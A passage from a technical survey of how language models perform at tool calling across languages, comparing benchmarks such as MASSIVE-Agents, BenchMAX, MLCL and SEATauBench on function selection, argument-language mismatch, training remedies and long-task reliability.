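Whether the smaller or larger model loses more accuracy when the language changes depends on the measure used. Between English and its worst language, Llama 3.2 3B fell from 18.42% exact matches to 0.52%, and the 405-billion-parameter model fell from 46.32% to 12.04%. The larger model lost more percentage points (34 versus 18), and its failure rate rose by a larger factor (1.6 versus 1.2). But the smaller model lost a larger share of its English score, keeping 3% of it compared with the larger model's 26%.

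Points mislead here because a model can't lose more of them than it has. A well-known benchmark uses points all the same. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *BenchMAX*, tested tool use and other skills in 17 languages and defined the gap as

GAP = the average, over all languages l except English, of max(s(English) − s(l), 0)

where s is the model's score in a language. The "max" means that a language in which the model beats its English score counts as a gap of zero, so it can't cancel out losses elsewhere. Huang and colleagues found that, in most model families, the larger model had the smaller gap on only slightly more than half of the tasks.

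The tool task used 318 translated requests, with function descriptions left in English. The effect of model size on average scores across the 17 languages depended on the model family. Qwen2.5 rose from 48.9% with 7 billion parameters to 66.7% with 32 billion. Llama 3.1 scored 45.0% with 8 billion and 44.3% with 70 billion, and InternLM2.5 fell from 53.2% with 7 billion to 26.6% with 20 billion.

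The next table applies the formula to the exact-match scores from MASSIVE-Agents.

| Model | English | Average of the other 51 languages | Gap in points | Share of English score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.00% | 0.23% | 0 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.42% | 4.05% | 14.4 | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.00% | 8.88% | 11.1 | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.21% | 18.47% | 15.9 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.32% | 25.20% | 21.1 | 54% |

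This formula gives the 1-billion-parameter model no gap between languages, because it got nothing right in English. The 8-billion-parameter model has the next smallest gap, although it got only about one call in eleven right in other languages. The share kept ranks the models more sensibly, and it stops improving between 70 and 405 billion parameters.

Ratios are also unreliable when scores are close to zero. The 3-billion-parameter model's 0.52% is a single correct call, and two more would have raised the share it kept in its worst language from 3% to 9%. The 22% in the table is more reliable than the 3% because it averages over many languages.

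How model sizes compare depends on which score is used, as well as on whether the drop from English is measured in points or as a ratio. On function selection, the 3-billion-parameter model dropped 33 points between English and the average of the other languages, the 8-billion-parameter model 10 and the 405-billion-parameter model 7. The smallest model had the largest drop by either measure. Someone choosing a model for Amharic speakers only needs to compare the Amharic scores.

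### From syntax errors to wrong functions

Kulkarni and colleagues sorted the failures of six models by type. Llama 3.2 1B failed mostly by writing calls with invalid syntax, which they attributed to its difficulty following instructions in such a long prompt. Medium and large models failed mostly by writing calls with valid syntax that named the wrong function, left out a required argument or gave it a wrong value. Models of all sizes mostly used the functions in the prompt rather than inventing new ones.

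The function selection score doesn't cleanly separate syntax errors from wrong choices of function, because it appears to count a call that the parser can't read as a wrong choice. The 1-billion-parameter model's score of 2.50% is close to the 1.8% expected from random guessing among 55 functions, but this may be due more to its syntax than to its understanding. Constrained decoding would remove the syntax errors and show whether the model can choose the right function.

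A model can choose the right tool but fail to format the call correctly. *VoiceAgentBench* (Jain, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) gave models spoken requests and searched each reply for the name of the right tool, regardless of format. When Qwen2.5-Omni 7B had to pick from a list in English, it named the right tool 95.3% of the time, but none of its calls had the required structure. Parsing the calls before checking the tool name would have given the model zero for both tool choice and structure.

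Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, found a similar gap in watt-tool-8B, a small model built for tool calling. It scored 88.3% on tool selection but produced the required format only 5.5% of the time, because it left out the written reasoning that was part of the format. This omission might not matter to a developer who needs only the call.

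Comments outside the call may also explain why three models in MASSIVE-Agents did best in Thai rather than English. The table gives their exact-match scores with the main prompt and with a second prompt that included an example and forbade comments more explicitly.

| Model | English, main prompt | Thai, main prompt | English, second prompt | Thai, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 17.9% | 27.2% | 59.5% | 58.6% |
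| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.4% | 45.0% | 62.6% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2% | 40.8% | 52.1% | 55.0% |

Kulkarni and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to add explanations or questions before the call when the prompt was in English, which broke the syntax. They don't directly explain the Thai scores, but this tendency would explain them if it was also more common when the request was in English. The function selection scores fit that explanation. With the main prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.8% on function selection in English and 86.9% in Thai. With the second prompt, it scored about 94% in both languages, and both it and Claude 3 Opus lost their Thai lead on exact matches.

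Llama 3.1 70B still scored slightly higher in Thai than in English, so comments can't fully explain the difference. With the main prompt, it filled in the arguments correctly for about 46% of the functions it had chosen correctly in both languages, so its advantage in Thai arose before that stage. The Thai sample also covers 50 functions rather than 55, and those requests may be easier. None of this suggests that the models know Thai better than English. A good score in a language can depend heavily on the prompt, a problem that affects tests of tool calling in general.

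### The language of the tool descriptions

Kulkarni and colleagues tested in six languages whether models match a request to a function more easily when the function's description is in the same language, such as a Hindi description for a Hindi request. They machine-translated either the function descriptions alone or both the descriptions and the instructions, and kept the function names in English. The table shows the relative change in exact-match accuracy when the request and the translation were in the same language.

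| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions only | Llama 3.1 8B, both | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, descriptions only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | −3% | +6% | +4% | −6% |
| German | −15% | −7% | +15% | +4% |
| Spanish | −43% | +5% | +2% | −7% |
| Hindi | −46% | −61% | +45% | +29% |
| Japanese | −20% | −73% | +29% | +14% |
| Chinese | −20% | −27% | +14% | −2% |

These drops are relative to scores that were often already low. The 73% drop in Japanese means that Llama 3.1 8B went from 15 correct calls out of 190 to 4. When the whole prompt was in Hindi, it went from 28 out of 185 to 11, which is too large a drop to dismiss as noise.

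The small model lost accuracy in all six languages when only the descriptions were translated. In the three European languages, it did better when the instructions were translated too, which suggests that mixing languages caused part of the loss. In Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, translating the instructions as well lowered accuracy further. The model probably followed instructions less reliably in those languages, as the small models in IndicIFEval did in Hindi.

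Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 did best with English instructions and translated descriptions. Amazon's Nova Pro also improved in all six languages when the team translated only the descriptions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the team grouped with the smaller models, got slightly better in German and worse in the other five.

Some of the large gain in Hindi must have come from better arguments, not just better function choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 already chose the right function for 93.5% of Hindi requests and the wrong one for only 12, yet translating the descriptions produced 17 more correct calls. English descriptions may have led the model to write English values where the test expected the user's Hindi words. If so, translating them could cause errors with a service that expects English values.

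*Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (Kubrak, El-Moselhy and colleagues, 2026) examined the same question with newer models. The team translated the Berkeley leaderboard into Arabic and varied the language of the user's request, the tool definitions and the system prompt (the model's standing instructions). They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 14 types of task in all eight combinations, then compared pairs of runs that differed in the language of only one part.

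The language of the request mattered most. English requests scored higher in 350 pairs, Arabic requests scored higher in 10, and the other 32 were ties. English tool definitions scored higher in 322 pairs and Arabic ones in 37. The language of the system prompt had a much smaller effect, also in favour of English. Accuracy was lowest when both the request and the tool definitions were in Arabic, so matching the two languages did not help.

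Such lopsided counts show that the loss is consistent, but they don't measure its size. Kubrak and colleagues put the average loss from an Arabic request at 5 to 10%, though on some tasks accuracy fell from 80–90% to 40–60%. The loss was larger on tasks that needed several calls than on simple calls or questions about whether any tool was relevant. An agent may therefore correctly decide whether an Arabic request needs a tool but fail to complete a request that needs several calls.

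The result seems to contradict the gains that larger models made from translated descriptions in MASSIVE-Agents. One likely reason is that the Arabic definitions also had translated names, so the model had to write Arabic names in its calls. Another is that the Arabic scores cover whole calls, including the argument values. Developers who translate their descriptions would do well to keep the names in English and test the exact model they plan to use. This advice applies to single calls, since localised tool schemas may work differently in long tasks.

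Translation quality may also have affected the results, since Kubrak and colleagues used automatic translation with little human checking. In BenchMAX, Llama 3.1 70B scored 44.3% on the tool task with translations corrected by native speakers, 43.7% with a translation by GPT-4o-mini, and 23.0% with unedited output from Google Translate. Automatic translation can therefore nearly halve a score or barely change it, depending on its quality.

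### Small models that keep up

Among newer and more specialised models, size is less closely linked to choosing the right function. In the Arabic study, the best of the five models was one of the smallest, a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons before it answers. Its average rank on Arabic requests was 1.29, where 1 is best, compared with 3.12 for Qwen3-30B and 3.35 for Llama 3.3 70B. It beat the ordinary Qwen3-4B in 96 of 112 comparisons, but used more tokens.

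The reasoning model's rank improved in Arabic partly because the other models got worse, as Kubrak and colleagues point out, so its rank does not show how good its Arabic calls were. The ordinary Qwen3-4B scored 100% on its best English task and 82% on its best Arabic one.

Training also mattered more than size in Zhang and Zhu's test, which covers 3,571 real web services and requests in 29 languages. Its selection score, F1, penalises both missing and unnecessary tools. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models scored 47.5% with 3 billion parameters, 53.2% with 7 billion and 51.8% with 72 billion, while Watt-tool-8B scored 88.3%, close to GPT-4o's 89.0%. About 69% of the requests are in English, and the other languages have different requests, so these scores don't show how performance varies by language.

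VoiceAgentBench shows the language gap in newer models more clearly. It contains about 6,000 synthetic spoken requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Malayalam. In one setup, the speech recogniser Whisper transcribed the request and a text model wrote the tool call, always in English. Jain and colleagues also replaced Whisper's transcripts with the correct text for the five Indian languages other than Hindi. The table shows how often each text model chose the right tool from a list.

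| Text model | English speech | Speech in the five languages | Correct text in the five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 98.3% | 81.7% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1% | 67.8% | 92.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.9% | 82.8% | 95.7% |

Most of the gap came from the speech recogniser. Given the correct text, the 8-billion-parameter model chose tools almost as well as the 70-billion-parameter one, and both came close to their English scores. In Hindi, which Whisper transcribes better, all three models scored about 93% from speech. Gemma's low score in the middle column is largely due to Telugu, where it chose the right tool 12.2% of the time. The other two models scored 86% and 91% there with the same recogniser, so something other than the transcripts must have gone wrong.

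Small models that take in speech directly had more trouble. Kimi-Audio 7B chose the right tool for 94.2% of the English requests and 65.1% of those in the six Indian languages. Qwen2.5-Omni 7B's accuracy was 95.3% in English and 49.8% in the Indian languages. Since these models produce no separate transcript, their scores don't show whether they misheard the request or understood the words but chose the wrong tool.

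For text, the results are encouraging for at least five Indian languages, though far less is known about how models this recent perform in Amharic or Javanese. Qwen3 8B named the right tool 94% of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. It was less reliable at filling in the arguments. On the same task and with the same correct text, it got them right for 65.0% of requests, compared with 76.7% for Llama 3.3 70B.

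## Filling in argument values in the language the tool expects

Models often pick the right function but fill in the arguments wrongly. Qwen3 8B did this for about a third of the requests in five Indian languages. One cause is language mismatch, where the value has the right meaning but is in the wrong language. This hardly ever happens when everything is in English.

In the earlier weather example, the service finds nothing under न्यूयॉर्क (New York) because it compares characters, and the Hindi name shares none with the English name. The lookup would work only if someone had stored the Hindi name as an alias.

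A model can pass Hindi to a tool that expects English, or English to a tool that expects the user's own language. Two studies from 2026 each measured a different one of these errors, so a value that is correct in one study can be an error in the other.

### How MLCL tests for mismatch

Luo and colleagues studied tools that expect English. Their benchmark, MLCL, takes questions from the fourth version of BFCL in which the model has several functions to choose from and the user writes only once. GPT-5 translated the questions into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, and team members who speak those languages checked the results. Each question has a fully translated version and a partly translated one, which leaves the words needed for the argument values in English. The weather request would look like this in Hindi:

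| Version | Request | Correct values |
|---|---|---|
| English | What will the weather be like in New York over the next 7 days? | "New York", 7 |
| Partly translated | अगले 7 दिनों में New York का मौसम कैसा रहेगा? | "New York", 7 |
| Fully translated | अगले सात दिनों में न्यूयॉर्क का मौसम कैसा रहेगा? | "New York", 7 |

The team tested 13 models: three versions of GPT-5, DeepSeek V3.2, two Llama 3.1 models, five Qwen3 models and two Granite 4 models. The smaller ones include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

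Luo and colleagues sorted the errors into eight classes, from most to least severe, because exact-match scoring would count every wrong call the same way. In the invented examples below, the tool expects "New York".

| Error class | Example |
|---|---|
| Syntax error | A call that the parser can't read |
| Function-level error | A wrong function name or a missing location |
| Language mismatch, wrong value | मुंबई (Mumbai) |
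| Language mismatch, related value | अमेरिका (America) |
| Language mismatch, same meaning | न्यूयॉर्क (New York) |
| No mismatch, wrong value | "Mumbai" |
| No mismatch, related value | "America" |
| No mismatch, same meaning | "New York City" |

The paper doesn't clearly separate two of these classes. It defines "same meaning" with a mismatch as values that don't quite match the intended meaning, and it defines a related value the same way. This makes it harder to know how many mismatched values would have worked after a correct translation.

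### Mismatch in Chinese and Hindi, misunderstanding in Igbo

Full translation caused many more failed calls in Chinese, Hindi and Igbo. In Chinese and Hindi, most of the increase came from models writing values in the user's language where the tool expected English. Luo and colleagues judged that most of these values had the right meaning, so the models had understood the request. This mismatch was most common in Chinese and least common in Igbo, where misunderstood requests made up a larger share of the errors.

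*An Actionable Diagnosis of Multilingual, Multi-Agent Planning Failures* (Pahuja, Brokman and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in teams of agents. The teams' plans more often got the request's entities or operations wrong in languages with less text on the web.

Luo and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to copy words into a call from a language they have seen often. The alphabet may also matter. Igbo uses Latin letters, and a name like New York can look the same in Igbo as in English, so a model can copy it and get the right value by accident. A low-resource language in another script, such as Amharic, would help separate the two explanations, but MLCL doesn't include one.

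Partly translated requests caused far fewer mismatches than fully translated ones. Several models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, also made fewer errors on them, and in some cases did at least as well as in English. Luo and colleagues conclude that many models understand other languages about as reliably as English once the mismatch is removed.

That conclusion is probably too strong. The words left in English are exactly the ones the call needs, so they stand out in a Chinese or Hindi sentence and show the model which values to use. This could explain how a model does better on a mixed request than on an English one. The result is good evidence that the models could handle the rest of the sentence, but weaker evidence that they could have found the right values without this cue.

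The team also paraphrased the requests or replaced words with synonyms. In English this caused many more failures, because the models' argument values followed the new wording and no longer matched the reference. It made little further difference to fully translated requests, where such mismatches already caused most of the errors.

### Larger models were not always better

Size helped most clearly in the Llama family. Llama 3.1 70B made fewer syntax errors than the 8B version and wrote values in English more often, with or without an instruction to do so. It still did slightly worse on partly translated requests, because it wrote whole numbers where the reference had decimals. Luo and colleagues ruled out a parsing bug but could not explain this behavior.

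The three GPT-5 models performed similarly, with the full version slightly ahead. Among the Qwen3 models, the 14-billion-parameter one beat the 30-billion one (Qwen3-30B-A3B), and the 80-billion one was only slightly better than the 32-billion one. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the 30- and 80-billion models using only some of their parameters for each token. The larger Granite 4 model did worse than the smaller one in Chinese but better in Igbo.

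The 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was also the best of its family in Igbo. Both Igbo results make sense if larger models know more Igbo. Writing English values for a Chinese request depends more on following a convention, and larger models don't necessarily do that better. A developer may therefore be able to fix many of a small model's errors in Chinese or Hindi without changing the model, but errors in Igbo will be harder to fix.

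### Three remedies without retraining

Luo and colleagues tested three ways to get English values without retraining the model.

- **An instruction.** The system prompt tells the model to pass all parameter values in English.
- **Translation before the call.** The model translates the whole request into English and then works from the translation.
- **Translation after the call.** The model writes the call from the original request, and then translates the values into English before the software runs it.

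All three reduced mismatch in Chinese and Hindi, but none restored the models' English performance. Models followed the instruction inconsistently. The instruction helped Llama 3.1 8B less than the 70-billion-parameter version, had mixed effects on the Qwen3 models and did little for Granite 4.

Translating before the call generally worked better than translating the argument values afterward, because the model had the whole sentence as context. The Chinese word 苹果, for example, can mean the fruit or the company Apple, and the argument value alone doesn't show which is meant.

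Translation can remove the mismatch and still produce a value that fails. For example, Luo and colleagues accepted translations of "queen-size bed" that meant "a large bed", since many languages have no exact equivalent. Translating that back into English gives "large bed", which doesn't match the reference. No model could reliably recover the original wording, because the translated request no longer contains it. Some of the remaining gap therefore comes from how the test was made, although a real service with a fixed list of bed sizes would reject "large bed" too.

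In Igbo, the remedies did little and sometimes made things worse. Mismatch was already rare, so there was little for them to fix. A simple calculation shows how translating first can help in one language and do harm in another. Let e be a model's accuracy on English requests, d its accuracy on the original requests, and t the share of translations that keep everything the call needs. If a bad translation always ruins the call, then

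accuracy after translation = t × e

and translation helps only if t is greater than d / e. Take an invented model with e = 90% and d = 50%. If 80% of its Hindi translations are good enough, accuracy rises to 72%, which is better than 50% but still short of 90%. If only half of its Igbo translations are good enough, accuracy falls to 45%.

The same model both translated and called the tools in these tests, so a model that misread Igbo would also mistranslate it. A separate translation model might do better. The Igbo results come from DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5, and a model small enough for a phone would probably translate Igbo worse than either.

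### Amazon's test of the opposite mismatch

*When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) studies the opposite error, which it calls Argument Language Mismatch. Under its rule, a value that comes from the user should stay in the user's language unless the function's description explicitly requires another. A model should therefore pass a Spanish speaker's order to a food-ordering service in Spanish, and the typical error is to pass it in English.

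The team translated an earlier version of BFCL and scored each call at five stages. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's results in Spanish before any extra training. The two test sets differ in how many examples use a function that also appears in the training data.

| Metric | What has to be right | 17% overlap | 6% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool invocation detection | Whether to make a call | 99.6% | 99.7% |
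| Tool selection accuracy | The function | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| Argument completion accuracy | All required argument names | 91.5% | 94.6% |
| Argument language consistency | The language of the values | 52.3% | 45.9% |
| Function call match | The whole call, including the values | 32.3% | 22.2% |

Each row counts only the calls that passed every row above it. On the set with 17% overlap, the model lost 39 points because its values were in the wrong language and another 20 because they were wrong in some other way. A judge model scored the language of the values, and the last metric accepted exact matches and values with a similar meaning.

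These figures overstate how common mismatch is because the team kept only 832 examples, about 16% of the dataset, chosen because they had a translated argument value or a model had already produced a mismatch on them. Scaled to the whole dataset, the losses at the language stage come to roughly 6 to 8% of examples.

Chauhan and colleagues also estimate how much of the remaining failure is due to mismatch, using the formula

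(language consistency − function call match) / (100 − function call match)

The formula's numerator counts calls that passed the language check and failed afterwards. Its results, 30% before training and 47% after one form of reinforcement learning, therefore make mismatch seem to become more important as the model improves. The calls that failed the language check are the difference between argument completion and language consistency. By that measure, mismatch's share of failures fell from 58% before training to 36% after it, and wrong values in the right language became the larger problem.

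### Training a model to keep the user's language

Chauhan and colleagues compared two kinds of training, using Spanish examples only. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct calls. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own calls and a program rewards the better ones. The more successful of the two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO, had the model write eight answers to each request and compared each answer's reward with the group's average:

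advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant)

Training then made answers with a positive advantage more likely. In the most detailed reward scheme, the reward for a call with the right function and argument names was the average of its arguments' language scores. An argument scored 2.5 for an exact language match, 2.0 for the right language with slightly different wording and 1.0 for the wrong language. GRPO got 55.3% of calls fully right with this scheme, compared with 43.3% with a cruder scheme that gave every call one of three rewards.

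The next table gives the results for Qwen2.5-14B on the set with 17% overlap. It compares the methods after a similar amount of training, and again using the version of each model that did best on separate validation data.

| Training | Language right, similar training | Language right, best version | Whole call right, similar training | Whole call right, best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | – | 32.3% | – |
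| Supervised | 63.8% | 79.1% | 40.4% | 67.4% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 74.0% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Supervised, then GRPO | 75.3% | 79.3% | 54.0% | 61.3% |

After similar training, the share of fully correct calls was 11 points higher with GRPO than with supervised fine-tuning. With the best version of each model, supervised fine-tuning led by 12 points. One possible reason is that GRPO's reward was almost entirely for language, so a fluent Spanish value got nearly full marks even if it was wrong.

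The size of that lead is uncertain because the paper gives two different results for the best GRPO model. In a separate comparison of reinforcement learning methods, apparently with the same reward, the model scores 81.2% for language and 66.9% for whole calls, which would make it about level with supervised fine-tuning. Either way, supervised fine-tuning, which is simpler, did about as well as GRPO or better.

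As a side effect, supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's English score on a set of school arithmetic problems from 70.8% to 62.2%, while GRPO left it almost unchanged at 70.4%. The average over five languages fell from 67.2% to 64.7% with supervised fine-tuning and to 66.8% with GRPO.

The gains from training in Spanish partly carried over to Italian, Dutch and French, where average language consistency rose from 45.6% to about 58% with either method. In Dutch, supervised fine-tuning lowered it slightly, from 55.2% to 53.3%, while GRPO raised it to 57.2%. These languages are all European and have plenty of training text. The team also translated the dataset into Hindi but reports no Hindi results, so the study doesn't show whether the gains would carry over to Hindi or to a language with less training text, such as Igbo.

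On the set with 6% overlap, GRPO also raised the language consistency of the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 41.5% to 68.1%, above the 60.5% of a 32-billion-parameter model without GRPO training. This comparison covers only the language of the values, so the smaller model may still have made more mistakes in their content.

Simply telling the 14-billion-parameter model to preserve the user's language helped much less, raising language consistency from 52.3% to 59.9% and whole-call accuracy from 32.3% to 36.1%. The team found that values often reverted to English when the function's documentation was in English. This fits the earlier finding by Kulkarni and colleagues that Hindi descriptions helped a large model on a test that required Hindi values.

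### One food order under both rules

Chauhan and colleagues give the example of a Spanish speaker who says "Añade pan sin gluten a mi pedido" ("Add gluten-free bread to my order"). The function is add_item, and its only argument is the item. The table applies each study's rule to four possible values of that argument.

| Value of item | MLCL's rule (English expected) | Amazon's rule (Spanish expected) |
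|---|---|---|
| "gluten-free bread" | Right | Language mismatch |
| "pan sin gluten" | Language mismatch, same meaning | Right |
| "bread" | Related but incorrect | Language mismatch |
| "pan" | Language mismatch, related value | Right language, wrong value |

A model that always copies the user's words would do well under Amazon's rule and badly under MLCL's. Translating the order into English before the call would fix the error on MLCL but cause it on Amazon's test. Because the rules conflict, Amazon's training would probably also lower a model's score on MLCL, though neither team tested this.

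The right answer for the customer depends on how the restaurant stores its menu. If the menu is in Spanish, a strict search for "gluten-free bread" finds nothing, and the agent can at least report that. A looser search might match only the word for bread and order an ordinary loaf, which is dangerous for someone with coeliac disease.

The two rules don't contradict each other as long as the tool's language is known. Luo and colleagues describe English values as a common convention and don't argue that tools should work that way. Amazon's rule makes an exception for functions that explicitly require another language. But many tool descriptions don't mention language, so the model has to guess, influenced by both the user's Spanish and the documentation's English.

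Chauhan and colleagues did not apply their own rule consistently. Their instructions for translating the dataset keep city names in English by default, but one of their examples treats "París" as the right destination for a flight and "Paris" as a mismatch. In an example about currency conversion, the reward is 2.125 for a call with "dollars" and 1.375 for one with "dólares", although they write that the reward favours the user's language. The scheme would give those rewards if the tool expected English. This may be a slip, but training on rewards like these would teach the model the opposite of what the team wanted.

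### What the schema would have to state

A field with the type "string" accepts any language, so the developer has to state the expected language somewhere else, such as in the field's description. One language for the whole tool is often not enough. Suppose a Hindi speaker orders from a restaurant in Madrid. The relevant part of the schema might be:

```
"item": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Dish name exactly as on the menu, in Spanish."
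},
"note_to_kitchen": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Message to the cook. Translate into Spanish."
},
"customer_name": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "As the customer wrote it. Do not translate."
}
```

Here the dish has to be in Spanish, which is neither English nor the user's language. An older dataset for travel assistants, *GlobalWoZ* (2021), separates the speaker's language from the language of the country they are visiting. One of its four cases is an English speaker in a country with another language. The agent would then need to write foreign-language values for an English request, a case that neither MLCL nor Amazon's study covers.

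It is harder to decide which language a name should be in. When translating 200 pairs of test questions into Korean for *Repair, Not Improvement*, Lee (2026) had to make this choice in 37 of them. Lee kept a name in English if a tool would use it to look something up, as with the hotel Marina Bay Sands in a search for parking. Lee wrote ordinary place names such as Paris in Korean, because a Korean user would do so and no tool in the test had to match the English spelling. A weather service that looks up cities by their English names would need "Paris" in the call, whatever the user had written. The description therefore has to reflect how the software uses each value, because a model can't work that out from the name alone.

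The form of the value matters as well. A description might specify the format "City, State", or whether the model should copy "nine am" or convert it to "09:00". In MASSIVE-Agents, where values had to match the user's exact words, one prompt included an instruction to preserve them. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 42.7% on exact matches with that prompt and 23.7% with the standard one. The prompt also added an example and a firmer ban on comments, so the gain can't be attributed to the instruction about values alone.

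Developers can write these descriptions in English. When Kubrak and colleagues translated function names and descriptions into Arabic, accuracy usually fell, so asking in English for an Arabic value is probably safer than translating the whole schema. A clear description specifies which value is correct, but models may still fail to follow it, as they often did with the general instructions in both studies. Neither team tested separate instructions for each field.

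Software can catch some of the remaining errors. It can easily detect Hindi letters in a field that should be in English. Spanish is harder to detect because it shares most of its letters with English, and a word like "pizza" is the same in both.

A fixed list of permitted values avoids much of the problem. Before any training, the model in Amazon's study used the right language for 92.3% of arguments with such a list, compared with 48.5% of free-text arguments. Constrained decoding can enforce the list, although the model may still choose the wrong item from it.

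If a menu is too long to list, the developer could provide a search function that accepts queries in several languages and returns an item number, which the model then uses to place the order. The number is the same in every language, but a small model can get the extra search call wrong.

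## Completing tasks that take many steps

An extra search call may prevent a language mismatch, but it also adds a step that can fail. Suppose a task takes ten steps and fails if any step fails. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of its tasks. If switching to another language lowers its reliability by 5 points, to 93% per step, it completes 0.93¹⁰, or about 48%, which is a drop of more than 30 points.

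Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to show how long a task an agent can manage. If p is the chance of getting a step right and s is the success rate someone is willing to accept, the longest manageable task has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a success rate of 50%, that is about 34 steps at 98% reliability and fewer than 10 at 93%. Raising 98% to 99% doubles the length to about 69 steps, so a difference that looks trivial in a test of single calls can matter a great deal to an agent.

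### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier steps, and that the agent never repairs a mistake, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

Retrying failed steps helps an agent complete more tasks. Suppose the 93% agent notices half of its failed steps and retries each of those once, again with a 93% chance of success. Its reliability per step rises to 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.93, or about 96%, and it completes 68% of its tasks instead of 48%. But retries help only if the second attempt can succeed where the first failed. An agent that keeps sending न्यूयॉर्क (New York) to a weather service that accepts only English will fail every time.

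The agent also has to notice the failure. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test set in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from errors the software reported, though the weaker ones often did so by brute force. One model received 468 rejections before seven of its building commands succeeded. Errors that produce no message are harder to fix. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that agents rarely detected their first mistake and seldom recovered from it.

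Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Every model except the two with 4 billion parameters got the first turn right. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even Qwen3-32B had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. When the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its accuracy at turn 100 fell, and this happened with larger models too. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

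*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in a coding agent, whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that gap is probably due to files that are hard to edit, which cause both the first failure and the next one.

Other dependencies make long tasks easier than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on English-language workflows of up to 20 linked subtasks. Multiplying the subtasks' separate success rates predicted that 41.4% of the longest workflows would succeed, but 74.4% did. One reason is that the grader checked only the last subtask and the earlier results it depended on. Another is that a model that can handle the start of a workflow can usually handle the rest. The longest workflows also typically had fewer than 20 separate chances to fail, because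 successful runs needed a median of only 14 calls.

The formula therefore predicts performance poorly, and the only way to learn how well an agent completes long tasks in Thai is to test it on them. Most such tests use large models.

### Translating one part of the task at a time

In *SEATauBench*, Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) tested which part of a task lowers an agent's performance when that part is no longer in English. The agent works for an airline, a shop or a phone company and talks to a customer played by another language model. It has to follow the company's written policy and leave the database in the correct state. The team adapted these tasks to Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Mandarin Chinese, and ran each three times.

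The last column in the table is a measure of robustness, ρ³, which is pass^3 divided by pass@1.

| Setting | Conversation | Tool descriptions | Policy and database | Mean pass@1 | ρ³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | English | English | English | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Conversation | Translated | English | English | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Tools | English | Translated | English | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Whole domain | Translated | Translated | Translated | 0.51 | 0.62 |

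The agents were GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2.5. Translating only the conversation hardly changed their average score.

The drop to 0.55 in the tools setting may be due to a missing agent. According to the paper's text, this average covers two agents and the others cover three, although the detailed results list all three agents in every setting. The missing agent was probably Kimi-K2.5, which had the best English score. If so, translating the tool descriptions barely lowered the other two agents' scores, which average about 0.56 in English. Kimi-K2.5's detailed scores with translated tools average 0.78, slightly above its 0.75 in English.

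The function names stayed in English in this setting, unlike in the Arabic study by Kubrak and colleagues, where translating the definitions usually lowered accuracy. When Nguyen and colleagues tested tools in a mixture of languages in a separate experiment, the score did fall, from 0.68 to 0.55.

The loss in the fully translated setting is better established because all three agents were tested there. Thai had the lowest average, 0.45, and Chinese the highest, 0.58. Some combinations scored much lower. In the shop, Qwen3-235B scored 0.59 in English, its best result, and 0.25 after translation, its worst.

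The errors a judge model identified most often were skipping a required action, breaking a company rule and misreading the task. In the fully translated setting, each of the two most common errors occurred about six times per 100 agent turns, compared with 0.9 times for wrong arguments and 0.1 times for calls that broke the schema. Argument errors grew faster, however, to 2.8 times their English rate, compared with 1.3 times for errors in following policy.

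The team also inspected 16 cases in which agents had solved a task in English but never in one of the other languages. In 15 of them, the agents had left out part of a repair, such as topping up the customer's data or changing a setting on the phone. An agent that skips one of these steps gets no credit for the task, even if it does everything else correctly, so a modest rise in skipped steps causes a large drop in completed tasks.

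The robustness figures suggest that language mostly changes which tasks an agent can do, rather than making the agent more erratic. If every task had the same chance p of success, ρ³ would equal p², or 0.38 for the English baseline. The actual figure of 0.66 means agents tend to succeed repeatedly on some tasks and fail repeatedly on others. After full translation, ρ³ was still 0.62, though only 0.55 in Thai.

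In the fully translated setting, Qwen3-235B had the highest ρ³ but solved the fewest tasks, so a high ρ³ does not by itself show that an agent performs well. Across the three agents, pass^3 fell from roughly 0.41 in English to 0.32 after full translation.

English scores predicted average success in the other languages well, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. They predicted robustness less well, with correlations from 0.49 for Thai to 0.88 for Chinese. Each correlation is based on only nine data points, one for each pairing of an agent with a type of company.

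### From high-resource to low-resource languages

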